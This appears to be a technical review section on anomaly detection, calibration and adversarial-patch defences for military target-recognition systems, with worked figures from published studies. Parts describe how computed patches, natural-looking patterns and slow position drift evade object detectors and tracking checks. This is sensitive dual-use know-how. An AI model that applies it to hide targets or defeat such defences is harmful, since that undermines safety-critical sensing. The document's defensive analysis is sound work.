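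The radar study by Rainey and colleagues provides two points on such a curve. On real radar images, the most accurate of their four networks had a risk of 12.8% at full coverage. Removing the flagged images lowered coverage to 68% and risk to 8.3%. The penalties in Chow's rule determine whether this is a good trade. If the penalty for an error is 100, keeping every label gives an average penalty of 12.8 per image. If an operator who is always right takes the flagged images at a penalty of 2 each, the average falls to 6.3. At 10 each it is 8.9, and at 25 each the referrals add more to the total penalty than they remove by preventing errors.

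### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Engineers put aside n labelled images that the model did not train on. For each image they compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a large value marks a poor answer. They sort the values and take the one at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures they will accept. Call this value q. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every class whose probability is at least 1 − q. The guarantee is

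P(the correct label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 images and an accepted failure rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For a vehicle with probabilities of 55% for "tank", 40% for "truck" and 5% for "car", the set is "tank or truck". A system could refer every vehicle whose set has more than one label to the operator.

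The proof uses the rank of the new image's value among all 100 values. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, every rank is equally likely, so its value has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The 90% guarantee does not hold when field data differ from the calibration data, because the ranks are no longer equally likely. If the engineers calibrated in summer and snow pushes the probability of the correct class below the 0.3 cutoff in 35% of images, the sets contain the right label only 65% of the time, but the system still presents them as 90% sets. The method always fails for an unknown type of vehicle, because no set can contain a label that is missing from the list.

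Even without any change in the inputs, the guarantee covers only the average. The prediction sets could contain the right label for 95% of images of common trucks and 45% of images of a rare launcher that makes up a tenth of the data, and the average would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the average guarantee when the mix of inputs changes by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the field data. This requires knowing how the mix has changed, and the right label for a given input must stay the same, so the method cannot handle a new class of object.

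The same argument about ranks can be used to limit an anomaly detector's false alarm rate on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. Rainey and colleagues chose a cut-off meant to flag 1% of familiar images. It flagged 1.3% to 1.6% of new images of the familiar kind, and it flagged real images of the same targets many times more often.

### Confidence when conditions change

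Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Engineers sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and half are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

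*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of how this error changes when the data change. It tested many methods on images with increasing blur, noise and other corruption, as well as on text and advertising data. Confidence became less reliable with every method as the corruption grew, but ensembles degraded least. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data, worked well on familiar images but poorly on corrupted ones.

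*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compared older and current image classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on a set of difficult real ones. The older models' calibration got worse, as in 2019, but the current models stayed much better calibrated. Their calibration error could even be lower on the changed data than on familiar data, probably because some of them, such as the ConvNeXt design, are underconfident. For example, if a model is 70% confident and its accuracy falls from 85% to 72%, its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but it makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

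Results on satellite images are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added clouds to images to test models pretrained on large collections of Earth observation data. For one model under fairly heavy cloud, the calibration error was about 40 percentage points both before and after temperature scaling (0.400 and 0.403). The scaling did not help because it had been fitted only to clear images. Ensembles reduced the error, but much of it remained. A Gaussian-process layer, which bases its confidence partly on how close an input is to the training examples, roughly halved the models' overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

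A team that fields a satellite classifier therefore can't rely on good calibration results from ordinary photographs, or on a correction fitted in clear weather. It needs labelled images of cloud, snow and any other conditions the system will operate in. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 models to compare calibration methods that act during training with corrections applied afterwards.

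### Near and far novelty

Benchmarks sort unfamiliar inputs by how much they resemble the known classes. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a classifier learns from small photographs of things like cats, ships and trucks. Similar photographs of other classes count as "near" novelty, while very different material, such as handwritten digits or textures, counts as "far" novelty. For a system that knows the T-72 tank, a T-62 is near novelty and a screen of static is far novelty.

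Both kinds involve new classes. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) call this semantic shift and call a change in the appearance of known classes covariate shift. Rainey and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test only new classes. An anomaly detector can therefore do well on such a benchmark even if nobody has checked how often it raises an alarm over snow on a familiar tank.

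Object detectors need a different test from classifiers because they can miss an unknown object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark, groups unknown objects as near, far or "farther" according to how much they resemble the known classes. It measures how many unknown objects a system identifies, how many it overlooks and how many it labels as a known class. Leaving out the overlooked objects can make an anomaly detector seem much better than it is. Suppose 100 unknown vehicles drive past and the object detector draws boxes around 60 of them. If the anomaly detector flags 54 of those boxes, it has caught 90% of the boxes but only 54% of the vehicles.

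### Targets as anomalies in radar clutter

Maritime radar is a special case because the ordinary input is empty sea and the anomaly is the target. Radar engineers call unwanted echoes from waves clutter. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on 10,000 simulated samples without targets. They used 5,000 more to set a threshold on reconstruction error that gave a false alarm rate of 1%. In spiky clutter mixed with the receiver's own noise, the autoencoder detected more targets than the standard adaptive methods. In spiky clutter alone, some classical methods did better on weak echoes.

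Detection was harder on recordings of real sea. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) tested a more advanced autoencoder on two recordings from the South African coast, again with a false alarm rate of 1%. On the raw recordings, the autoencoder needed stronger echoes than the classical methods to reach the same detection rate. Adjusting each patch of sea using statistics from neighbouring patches improved its performance. The researchers then combined its score with that of a classical method. The combination could detect echoes about 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the classical method alone on one recording, and 0.5 to 1 decibel weaker on the other. An echo 1 decibel weaker has about 20% less power. The gain is modest, and it comes from adding reconstruction error to an established method.

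Radar images of ships allow a similar test. *GEPC* (2026) treats patches of empty sea as familiar and patches containing a ship as unfamiliar, using ships from the same dataset and from a second one. A good result on the second dataset may partly reflect differences between the two datasets, rather than the presence of a ship alone. Scoring empty sea from the second dataset would show how much those differences contribute.

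### Unknown objects that look familiar

The more dangerous failure is an unknown object whose score is normal. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports a case of this. Inkawhich trained classifiers on seven of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a standard set of military radar images, with at most 25 labelled images per type. He then tested a softmax score on the other three types, simulated vehicles, random noise and handwritten digits, and averaged the results over 250 runs.

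With 25 images per type, the AUROC was 0.82 for the three unknown vehicle types, but only 0.22 for handwritten digits and 0.21 for noise. In almost four out of five pairings of a digit with a known vehicle, the digit was scored as more familiar. This shows that far novelty isn't always easier to detect than near novelty. Inkawhich calls the result surprising and leaves its cause to later work.

He greatly improved the result with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training set and teaches the classifier to give every class the same probability for them. The extra images were mostly radar pictures of ships, and none were digits or noise. The AUROC rose to 0.96 for digits and above 0.99 for noise. The technique helped least with the unknown vehicles, where the AUROC rose only to 0.84, and a military system has to deal with unknown vehicles much more often than with handwritten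 digits.

The result also depends on which vehicles are unknown. Lee and Kim trained a network on five MSTAR types, including the BMP-2 and BTR-60 troop carriers, and tested it with five others, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, then swapped the two groups. Both versions used a quarter of the available training images and the same 3,502 test images.

| Score | AUROC, first split | AUROC, groups swapped |
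|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| OpenMax | 0.74 | 0.62 |

OpenMax, an older method, adds an "unknown" class to the softmax. With a threshold fixed from the training data, the Mahalanobis score detected 80% of unknown vehicles in the first split and 9% after the swap. Lee and Kim's method, which compares features class by class, raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.45 to 0.63 after the swap but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.87 in the first split.

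Results on infrared images show the same dependence. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025) adds a second network to check the classifier's answer. It tests this method on mid-wave infrared (heat) images of eleven military and civilian classes from a US Army dataset. The AUROC was 0.90 with seven known classes and four unknown ones, 0.79 when the tracked vehicles were known and the wheeled group was unknown, and 0.87 when those two groups were swapped. Three other methods scored between 0.45 and 0.80 on the two harder splits between tracked and wheeled vehicles.

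The study also found that a more accurate classifier can be worse at rejecting unknown objects, which complicates the popular view that the two abilities improve together. A more modern network design raised accuracy on known vehicles in the seven-class test from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. The researchers shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes details that might distinguish vehicles, so the figures may not carry over to full-resolution images.

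Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, compared two newer methods with OpenMax, using a classifier that separated ships from clutter in optical satellite images. Both methods identified unknown images better than OpenMax did. They argue that identifying unknown images tells an operator whether to believe the classifier. That claim needs separate evidence that the flagged images are also the ones the classifier gets wrong.

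These failures probably occur because training strengthens only the features that help separate the known classes. If length is enough to distinguish the known vehicles, the model may represent a new vehicle of a familiar length as similar to them, even if its turret is unlike any in the training set. An enemy can also try to cause this similarity deliberately with a computed pattern.

In test data, this failure shows up as a low detection rate for particular unknown classes, often together with confident wrong labels. An average across classes can hide it. Testers can expose it by retraining the model without each known class in turn and reporting the worst result next to the average. This test will still miss objects unlike any class they have data for, so a good worst result doesn't guarantee that the system will flag those objects.

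### Harmless change that raises alarms

The opposite failure is flagging an input that the classifier handles well, such as most of the clean simulated images in the study by Rainey and colleagues. Discarding the flagged images made one network's results worse. It mislabelled 9% of all 1,345 clean images, but 17% of the 107 that remained after discarding. The other three networks had slightly lower error rates on the remaining images, but this required discarding between 48% and 91% of the images.

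A network's alarm rate can be a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers tested the same networks on 114 real radar images taken from about 30 degrees above the horizon, instead of roughly 15. One network had 88% of these images flagged and labelled only 26% of the full set correctly. Another had a higher alarm rate, 96%, even though it labelled 81% of the set correctly.

The pattern held across all 50 networks the researchers trained. They compared each network's accuracy with the share of images that passed as familiar. Among the four sets of radar images, they found a statistically significant correlation only for the real images from the usual angle, and it was weak, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

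When a detector flags harmless changes, the alarm rate in test data jumps while accuracy hardly moves, or the risk-coverage curve stays flat or rises as coverage falls. Finding this failure requires labelled images of known objects in new conditions. A test set made only of familiar images and unknown classes can't reveal it, because neither group includes harmless changes.

Engineers cannot remove both failures by moving the threshold. Inkawhich compared the scores of unknown vehicles with those of known vehicles viewed from 30 degrees instead of the usual angle, and the two groups overlapped heavily. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones from the new angle, while a looser one would let many unknown vehicles through. The alarms on known vehicles would often be needless, because the classifier still labelled 81% of those vehicles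 correctly from the new angle when trained on four classes with 25 images each.

More varied training data could reduce the overlap by making the new angle familiar. This works only for changes that engineers can foresee and collect data on, such as new angles, seasons and sensors. For other changes, a team can measure the overlap before fielding the system and tell commanders which known vehicles the system will flag as often as unknown ones, and in which conditions.

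## Detecting adversarial patches and camouflage

The scores described so far apply to a whole image or a whole object. An adversarial patch usually alters only part of a scene, so the system can also search the image for the patch itself. It can then cover the patch and continue, or raise an alarm.

### What a patch does and what traces it leaves

Many object detectors give each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. An attacker makes a patch by using a computer to search for a pattern that raises or lowers the model's scores as intended.

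Most research concerns patches that hide an object by lowering the detector's score for it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports outdoor tests of such patches on cars. One car in a side street scored 0.914 without a patch and 0.288 with printed strips on the ground around it. At the researchers' usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would no longer report the car.

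A patch can also raise the score of an empty spot, so the system reports a vehicle on a bare road. Unlike a decoy, such a patch does not have to look like a vehicle to a person. Other patches leave the bounding box in place but change its label, for instance from "tank" to "car".

When a vehicle is hidden from the object detector, there is no bounding box to check for a patch. Adversarial strips on the ground also lie outside the vehicle's outline. A patch detector therefore has to search the whole frame.

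Many computed adversarial patches have sharper contrasts between neighbouring pixels and more random-looking detail than ordinary surfaces do. They often look unrelated to the object they lie on, like a colourful poster on a car roof. They can also produce unusually large feature values inside the object detector. A patch may make a vehicle flicker in and out of the detector's output, which is detectable only by comparing frames.

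### Three ways to find a patch

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares nine empirical defences, which are supported by test results rather than a proof, and sorts them into three families.

Some methods learn to locate patches from examples. NAPGuard is an object detector trained on images with known patches to detect patches instead of people or vehicles. It outputs a rectangle around each suspected patch. In the evaluation, it took about half a second per image and had almost no effect on accuracy on images without patches. A related method, SAC, labels each pixel as patch or background and takes about a tenth as long.

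Other defences use prior knowledge of what patches look like. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Four neighbouring pixels on a car roof might have brightness values of 100, 102, 101 and 103, with differences of 2, 1 and 2 that add up to 5. Four pixels in a patch might have values of 20, 220, 40 and 240, with differences that add up to 580. LGS maps the regions with large differences. The original method smooths these regions, but Zheng and colleagues painted over them to treat all the defences alike. LGS took about 0.8 seconds per image and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 percentage points because it also covered harmless detail.

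The last family of methods uses generative models, which can produce or rebuild images. NutNet measures the reconstruction error described in the previous section on small blocks of the image. A block that its autoencoder rebuilds badly probably contains part of a patch. NutNet outputs a mask and fills the masked area with grey before passing the image to the object detector. It took about 0.07 seconds per image and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 points.

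### How the nine defences compared

Zheng and colleagues started from 1,000 photographs of people in two public collections. They used 13 published attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 patches. Most of the patches hide people. A few make detectors report people who aren't there, and for these the researchers used photographs without anyone in them. The resulting dataset has 94,000 images, 60% for training and 40% for testing. Earlier patch datasets had about 1,000 and 9,300 images. The attacker in these tests knows everything about the object detector, which is the worst case for an unprotected system.

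The main measure is average precision (AP), which combines the share of people found with the share of predicted boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect score is 100. The researchers also recorded how often attacks succeeded, how well each method's mask overlapped the real patch, and the time per image. The table shows results for patches meant to hide people, averaged over the 11 object detectors. "Lowest AP" is the worst result for any pairing of detector and attack. The figures for clean images come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025).

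| Method | Family | AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | AP on clean images | Seconds per image (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 30.7 | | 92.7 | |
| SAC | Locating | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 |
| PAD | Locating | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | 32 |
| AdYOLO | Locating | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 |
| NAPGuard | Locating | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.5 |
| LGS | Prior knowledge | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
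| Zmask | Prior knowledge | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | Prior knowledge | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 |
| DIFFender | Generative | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12 |
| NutNet | Generative | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 |

No family of methods is clearly best. The best methods recover most of the lost accuracy, but even with NutNet, AP remains 16 points below its level on clean images with no defense. PAD performs about as well on average but takes around half a minute per image, which is too slow for live video. The evaluation predates methods such as the style removal in *AntiStyler* (2026).

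The choice of object detector matters as much as the defence. With no defence, average precision (AP) under attack ranged from 4.6 for DDETR to 65.1 for YOLOv7. Two defences lowered YOLOv7's AP, NutNet to 63.7 and DIFFender to 56.5. A team that adds a patch defence therefore has to test it with its own object detector.

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other method, but NutNet let the fewest attacks succeed despite only average accuracy in locating them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence by how well the object detector works afterwards. That is sensible if the system will mask the patch and continue. The ranking could be different for an alarm, because an operator needs to know where the patch is and can handle only a limited number of false alarms. They did not count how many clean images each method would flag. The detector's average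 precision (AP) on clean images is only an indirect sign of false alarms, since a mask over empty pavement leaves AP unchanged but would still raise an alarm.

The supplement also tests one patch that makes detectors report people who aren't there, so a lower AP is better. On YOLOv2, for which the researchers computed the patch, AP was 35.4 without a defence. It fell to zero with PAD and NutNet and to 1.0 with NAPGuard, but stayed at 35.1 with AdYOLO, which detected the patch as a person. On SSD, another object detector, AP rose from 3.0 without a defence to 7.0 with SAC and more than 12 with Zmask and DIFFender, although the text names AdYOLO as the only defence that did worse than none. Neither test covers patches that change an object's label, so the evaluation gives little evidence of how the defences would handle a tank disguised as a car.

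Larger patches were easier to locate, but people were harder to detect after the patches were masked. Adding patches did less harm than enlarging them. NutNet's AP on YOLOv3 fell from 87.4 with one patch to 82.1 with three. Two defences with mathematical guarantees reached about 69 in the one-patch test. Those guarantees hold only under strict assumptions, such as a limit on the size and number of patches.

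Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres, in 540 frames. The patches weakened as the camera moved back, and average precision (AP) rose from about 60 to 85. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on. Most methods that had worked on digital images also worked on printed patches, but PAD often mistook people for patches and did worse than many of the others.

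### Printed patches seen from the air

Street photographs do not represent a drone's view well, and fewer experiments use aerial views. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 physical attacks on systems that detect people and four on systems that detect vehicles. *CBA* (2023), which covers patterns in the background around a target, still described physical attacks on aerial detection as somewhat scarce. According to Du and colleagues, two earlier groups had designed patches for aerial images but never printed them.

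Du and colleagues trained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead images and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They photographed printed patches from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They put some patches on car roofs and laid others as strips on the ground around a car. In the car park, unpatched cars scored above 0.9, while two cars with roof patches scored 0.315 and 0.396.

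*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reproduces fuller results from that experiment. Each result is a ratio of the average score with the patch to the average score without it. In the side street, roof patches gave ratios of 0.20 to 0.34, in sun and shade and on parked and moving cars. Ground strips gave 0.43 and 0.75. In the car park, roof patches gave 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75.

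A car that normally scores 0.9 drops below a threshold of 0.5 when the ratio is under about 0.56, so most of these patches would hide such a car in a typical frame. With the two weakest results, at about 0.75, the car would score 0.67, and the system would usually still report it.

The digital tests gave the opposite result. When Woo and Lee pasted patches into images, ground strips lowered the objectness score by 86% on average and roof patches by 73%. They suggest that strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, which is hard to keep constant outdoors, while a roof patch moves with the car. The outdoor comparison is small, with only two results for strips, but it is a reason not to rank threats, or choose what an alarm should look for, from digital images alone.

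These experiments use one older object detector and at most three civilian cars. They measure the attack but do not test any of the nine defences. Woo and Lee propose checking vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns, but do not build such a check.

### How far the street results carry over

The exact numbers and ranking from the pedestrian tests probably do not apply to aerial systems. The people in those photographs are often large in the frame, while a vehicle seen from a drone can be small. If each pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground, a 4.5-metre car is 30 pixels long and a patch one metre wide is about seven pixels across, which leaves a patch detector little texture to analyse. Distance also weakens the attack by blurring the pattern, but the outdoor results show that a patch can still work from 60 metres.

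Viewing angle may favour the attacker, because a drone directly overhead views a roof patch head-on, and the defences did worst at that angle at street level. Radar does not detect printed colours, and infrared cameras respond to heat, so an attacker would need a different kind of pattern for each of these sensors.

Both the street and aerial experiments assume that the attacker knows the object detector completely. Military models are usually secret, and Du and colleagues cite evidence that patches computed for one model often work less well on another. But they also note that some developers build on public models and that an attacker who obtains a system can study it. An attacker could realistically obtain one from a crashed drone.

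The general lessons from the street tests are easier to transfer because they aren't specific to pedestrians. A defence can mistake harmless detail for a patch, and a mask can cover the object the system is looking for. To get usable rates, a team would have to print patches, put them on the vehicles it cares about, and film them with its own sensor from its usual heights.

### Natural-looking patterns

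Some attackers search only for patterns that look like ordinary pictures. Zheng and colleagues tested two such attacks, which produce pictures of dogs. Without a defence, AP was 73.5 and 71.2 with these patches, compared with 34 to 44 for three attacks that produce abstract patterns, so the natural-looking patches were much less effective.

Making the patch look like a picture of a dog also makes it much harder to find. The overlap between SAC's mask and the patch was 21% of their combined area for one abstract attack, and less than 0.1% for one of the dog pictures. NAPGuard's overlap fell from 77% to 11%. Its defence raised AP by 43 points against the abstract patch and by 8 against the dog. Part of that gap arises because the dog picture had lowered AP less to begin with, but the overlap figures show that the methods also failed to find it.

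Detection methods trained on abstract patches can miss patches that look like natural pictures, such as a picture of a dog. Findings by Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods have never seen similar patches. In their statistical comparison, the abstract patches formed a fairly close group and the natural ones lay farther away. Researchers had previously thought that natural pictures were missed because they lack the fine, sharp detail of abstract patches, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in detail between the two kinds.

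One exception, an abstract pattern computed for YOLOv2, supports their explanation because it also lay far from the others and evaded NAPGuard. With NAPGuard in place, AP was 47 for that pattern and 73 for a more typical one. NAPGuard seems to miss patches more because they differ from its training examples than because they look natural. Anomaly scores have the same weakness with unfamiliar vehicles.

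If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three locating methods on their new dataset, and AP rose by an average of 15 points across 21 comparisons. The average gain is 12.5 points without one outlier, SAC's AP on a cloak pattern, which rose from 4 to 71. Neither the cloak pattern nor a T-shirt pattern was in the new training data, so the gains on them suggest some ability to generalise, though AdYOLO's AP on the cloak pattern rose only from 18 to 22. Training on a small older dataset made NAPGuard worse on both patterns.

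### Patterns that cover the whole vehicle

A local patch has an edge where the printed pattern meets ordinary paint. If a pattern covers the entire vehicle, there is no ordinary paint to contrast with it, so a method that looks for an odd region within an object finds none. The pattern's outer edge is the vehicle's outline, and a locating method trained on small rectangles has not learned to mark an area of that size and shape.

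Even when the system locates the whole pattern correctly, covering it with black erases the vehicle from the image, which is what the attacker wanted. The street tests showed a mild form of this problem. The methods located large patches well, but people were still hard to recover.

The public evidence in these papers is limited. Du and colleagues reported in 2021 that experiments covering entire cars had used only simulators or toy cars. Zheng and colleagues leave patterns printed on surfaces such as cars to future work.

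Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, instead train the object detector on manipulated images so that it finds the object despite the pattern. They report detection accuracy 29.7% higher than earlier defences under one attack with an all-over texture. They also note that most existing defences deal only with patches, the simplest kind of physical attack. However, this training does not produce an alarm, so a system that finds a camouflaged truck may give no sign that someone tried to hide it and would still need a separate check.

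The paint on the striped Russian trucks described earlier covers much of each vehicle, but no public evidence shows that anyone computed the pattern to fool a particular model. A contrast measure such as LGS would probably respond to the stripes, while a method trained on computed patches might not.

### Why nets, tyres, mud and battle damage set off alarms

The visual features used to detect patches are also common on vehicles at war. A camouflage net has many small shadows and sharp edges, so its brightness differences resemble those that LGS detects. Tyres on a hull are dark shapes with no obvious connection to the surface beneath. Mud hides familiar markings and can change a vehicle's apparent shape. Torn metal and burn marks produce irregular patterns that an autoencoder trained on intact vehicles would reconstruct badly.

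These predictions are based on how the methods work, but the pedestrian tests give them some support. In scenes much less cluttered than a battlefield, LGS and NutNet marked parts of ordinary backgrounds as patches, and PAD marked people as patches.

Any large covering can also disturb the object detector. As a control, Woo and Lee pasted a random pattern onto car roofs in digital images. AP fell from 56 to 20 with the random pattern and to 6 with a computed patch. They conclude that the computation causes most of the drop. Their objectness scores support that view, falling by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the computed patch. But the random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 AP points lost with the computed patch. Simulated weather alone lowered AP from 56 to 34. A vehicle missing from the detector's output is therefore weak evidence of a computed patch.

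Testers cannot always tell which alarms are false. Tyres that a crew lays on an aircraft's wings to confuse computer vision count as manipulation, but spare tyres strapped to a truck do not. A net meant to fool human observers may also fool a model. Deliberate and incidental cases can look the same in an image, and no patch detector can determine the crew's intention from it. Testers have to decide in advance how to count such cases, or two teams will report different false alarm rates for the same system.

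The most direct remedy is to add images of netted, muddy and damaged vehicles to the training data as ordinary examples. But once the anomaly detector treats nets as normal, an attacker can print a pattern that looks like a net.

### Masking the patch or referring the image

All nine defences end by masking the suspect region and running the object detector on the rest of the image. This is fast, needs no operator and works on a drone without a radio link. If the mask is in the right place, the system finds a vehicle it would otherwise have missed.

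If the mask is wrong, the system may lose an ordinary object without anyone knowing. How much this matters depends on how common patches are. NutNet costs 3.3 points of AP on a clean image and gains 45.8 on a patched one. If b is the share of images with a patch, masking improves the average only when

b × 45.8 > (1 − b) × 3.3,

which means that about 6.7% of images must contain patches. NAPGuard loses only 0.02 points on clean images and gains 45.2, so it breaks even at about 0.04%. In the invented day of surveillance, 0.05% of inputs were manipulated. NutNet would do more harm than good there, and NAPGuard would barely pay off. This is a rough calculation, since AP values don't average exactly and NAPGuard's loss is small enough for another set of photographs to change the result. It also treats all misses as equal, although a hidden missile launcher matters more than an overlooked car.

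When the system refers a suspected patch to an operator, a false alarm about a camouflage net takes up the operator's time, but the vehicle stays in the record. The force also learns from a correct alarm that an enemy is using patches in the area, information that masking alone discards.

The two responses work well together. The system could mask the region, run the object detector on both versions of the image, and compare the results. If masking makes a vehicle appear or disappear in the results, the region was affecting the output, and the system should refer it to an operator early. If nothing changes, the system could log the alarm and continue. The comparison will miss a pattern that covers the whole vehicle, because masking the pattern also hides the vehicle. The system should refer these cases to an operator whatever the result.

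The operator should see the original image next to the masked one. Some defences, such as DIFFender, use an image generator to fill the masked area with invented scenery, and a smooth stretch of generated road could persuade an operator that nothing was there. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of filling made little difference to the object detector, though plain black did slightly better than grey. A black rectangle is also better for the operator, who will not mistake it for part of the scene.

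## Checking inputs against physics and against earlier moments

A patch detector searches a single image for something odd. A system can also check whether the scene it reports is physically possible. For example, a truck cannot jump 50 metres between two frames, and a solid vehicle hides the ground behind it. Akowuah and Kong, who study attack detection in vehicles, use the term "physical invariant" for a property that a physical system always has. If an input breaks an invariant, either the input or the model's interpretation of it is wrong, so this check can catch kinds of manipulation that nobody has seen before.

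### The tracking test

A tracker already contains one such check. Before each new look at an object, it predicts the object's position from the last estimated position and speed. For a truck 100 metres along a road and moving at 10 metres a second, the prediction one second later is 110 metres. The gap between the measured position z and the predicted position ẑ is called the innovation, or residual:

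ν = z − ẑ.

How large a gap is suspicious depends on the precision of the prediction and of the sensor. The covariance matrix S describes the expected spread of the innovation. For a sensor that measures position directly, it is the sum of the prediction's uncertainty P and the sensor's noise R. Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.6 metres in each direction and the sensor has one of 1.2 metres. The variances add up to 2.56 + 1.44 = 4, so the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The test score is the squared normalised distance

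d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν,

which is the square of the Mahalanobis distance used earlier for image features. If the errors in the two directions are unrelated and have the same standard deviation σ, the score is simply

d² = (ν_x² + ν_y²) / σ².

If the errors also follow a bell curve, a genuine measurement in two dimensions scores above a threshold t with probability e^(−t/2). Setting this probability to 1% gives t = −2 × ln(0.01) = 9.21, so 99% of genuine measurements score below 9.21. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the system flags measurements more than about 6.07 metres from the predicted position. A measurement 6 metres away scores 36/4 = 9.0 and passes, while one 7 metres away scores 49/4 = 12.25 and is flagged.

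False alarms accumulate over a long track. Ten minutes of tracking at one look per second gives 600 looks, and about six valid measurements will fail the test. Engineers can reduce these alarms by requiring several failures close together. When trees hide the truck and leave a gap in the track, the prediction becomes less certain and the test becomes easier to pass. If the standard deviation grows to 4 metres, a 12-metre jump scores 9.0 and passes.

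### How small steps add up

The test limits how fast an enemy can shift the reported position, but not the total shift, because each measurement that passes also shapes the next prediction. Suppose a manipulated signal moves the reported position away from the true one by 1 metre per look, and the tracker's predictions already include the earlier shifts. Apart from ordinary noise, each innovation is then 1 metre and scores 0.25. After 300 looks, or five minutes, the reported position is 300 metres wrong.

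*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that, for a class of vehicle models, each residual can look statistically normal while the total deviation grows without limit. The deviation grows because nothing in the vehicle's own dynamics pulls a drifting position back to its true value. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in practical detectors, which respond well to a sudden offset but do not flag slow drift until the error is large.

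One improvement is to add up residuals over time with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each sensor, the running score is

C(k+1) = max(0, C(k) + |r(k)| − b),

where r(k) is the residual at look k and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The system raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 2 metres and a threshold of 10, a residual that stays at 4 metres triggers the alarm on the sixth look, although each look scores only 4 in the tracking test. A residual that stays at 1.9 metres never triggers it.

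Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, applied this method to a small drone and a model car. They recorded motor commands and sensor readings during several trips and used them to estimate unknown values in the equations of motion, such as the drone's thrust. Their software then predicted each new reading and ran CUSUM on the residuals. In one example attack on a drone's satellite navigation, the alarm came after 0.2 seconds. When a false camera image shifted the car's guide line by half a metre, the alarm came after 0.1 seconds. The method also detected false gyroscope readings faster than an earlier system that used simpler equations and a three-second window.

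These examples involve sudden offsets, which are easy to detect. Quinonez and colleagues explain that a slow attack can always do something without being detected, because no model predicts a drone's motion perfectly. If one did, the drone would not need sensors. They therefore propose judging a defence by how much damage an undetected attacker can do, which is more informative than a detection rate alone. Their method needs at least one combination of sensor and motor data that the attacker has not falsified.

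A targeting system has a harder task because it has access to its own drone's motor commands but has no advance information about when an enemy truck driver will brake or turn. Its predictions of the truck's movement are therefore less precise, which gives an attacker more room to manipulate the input without being detected.

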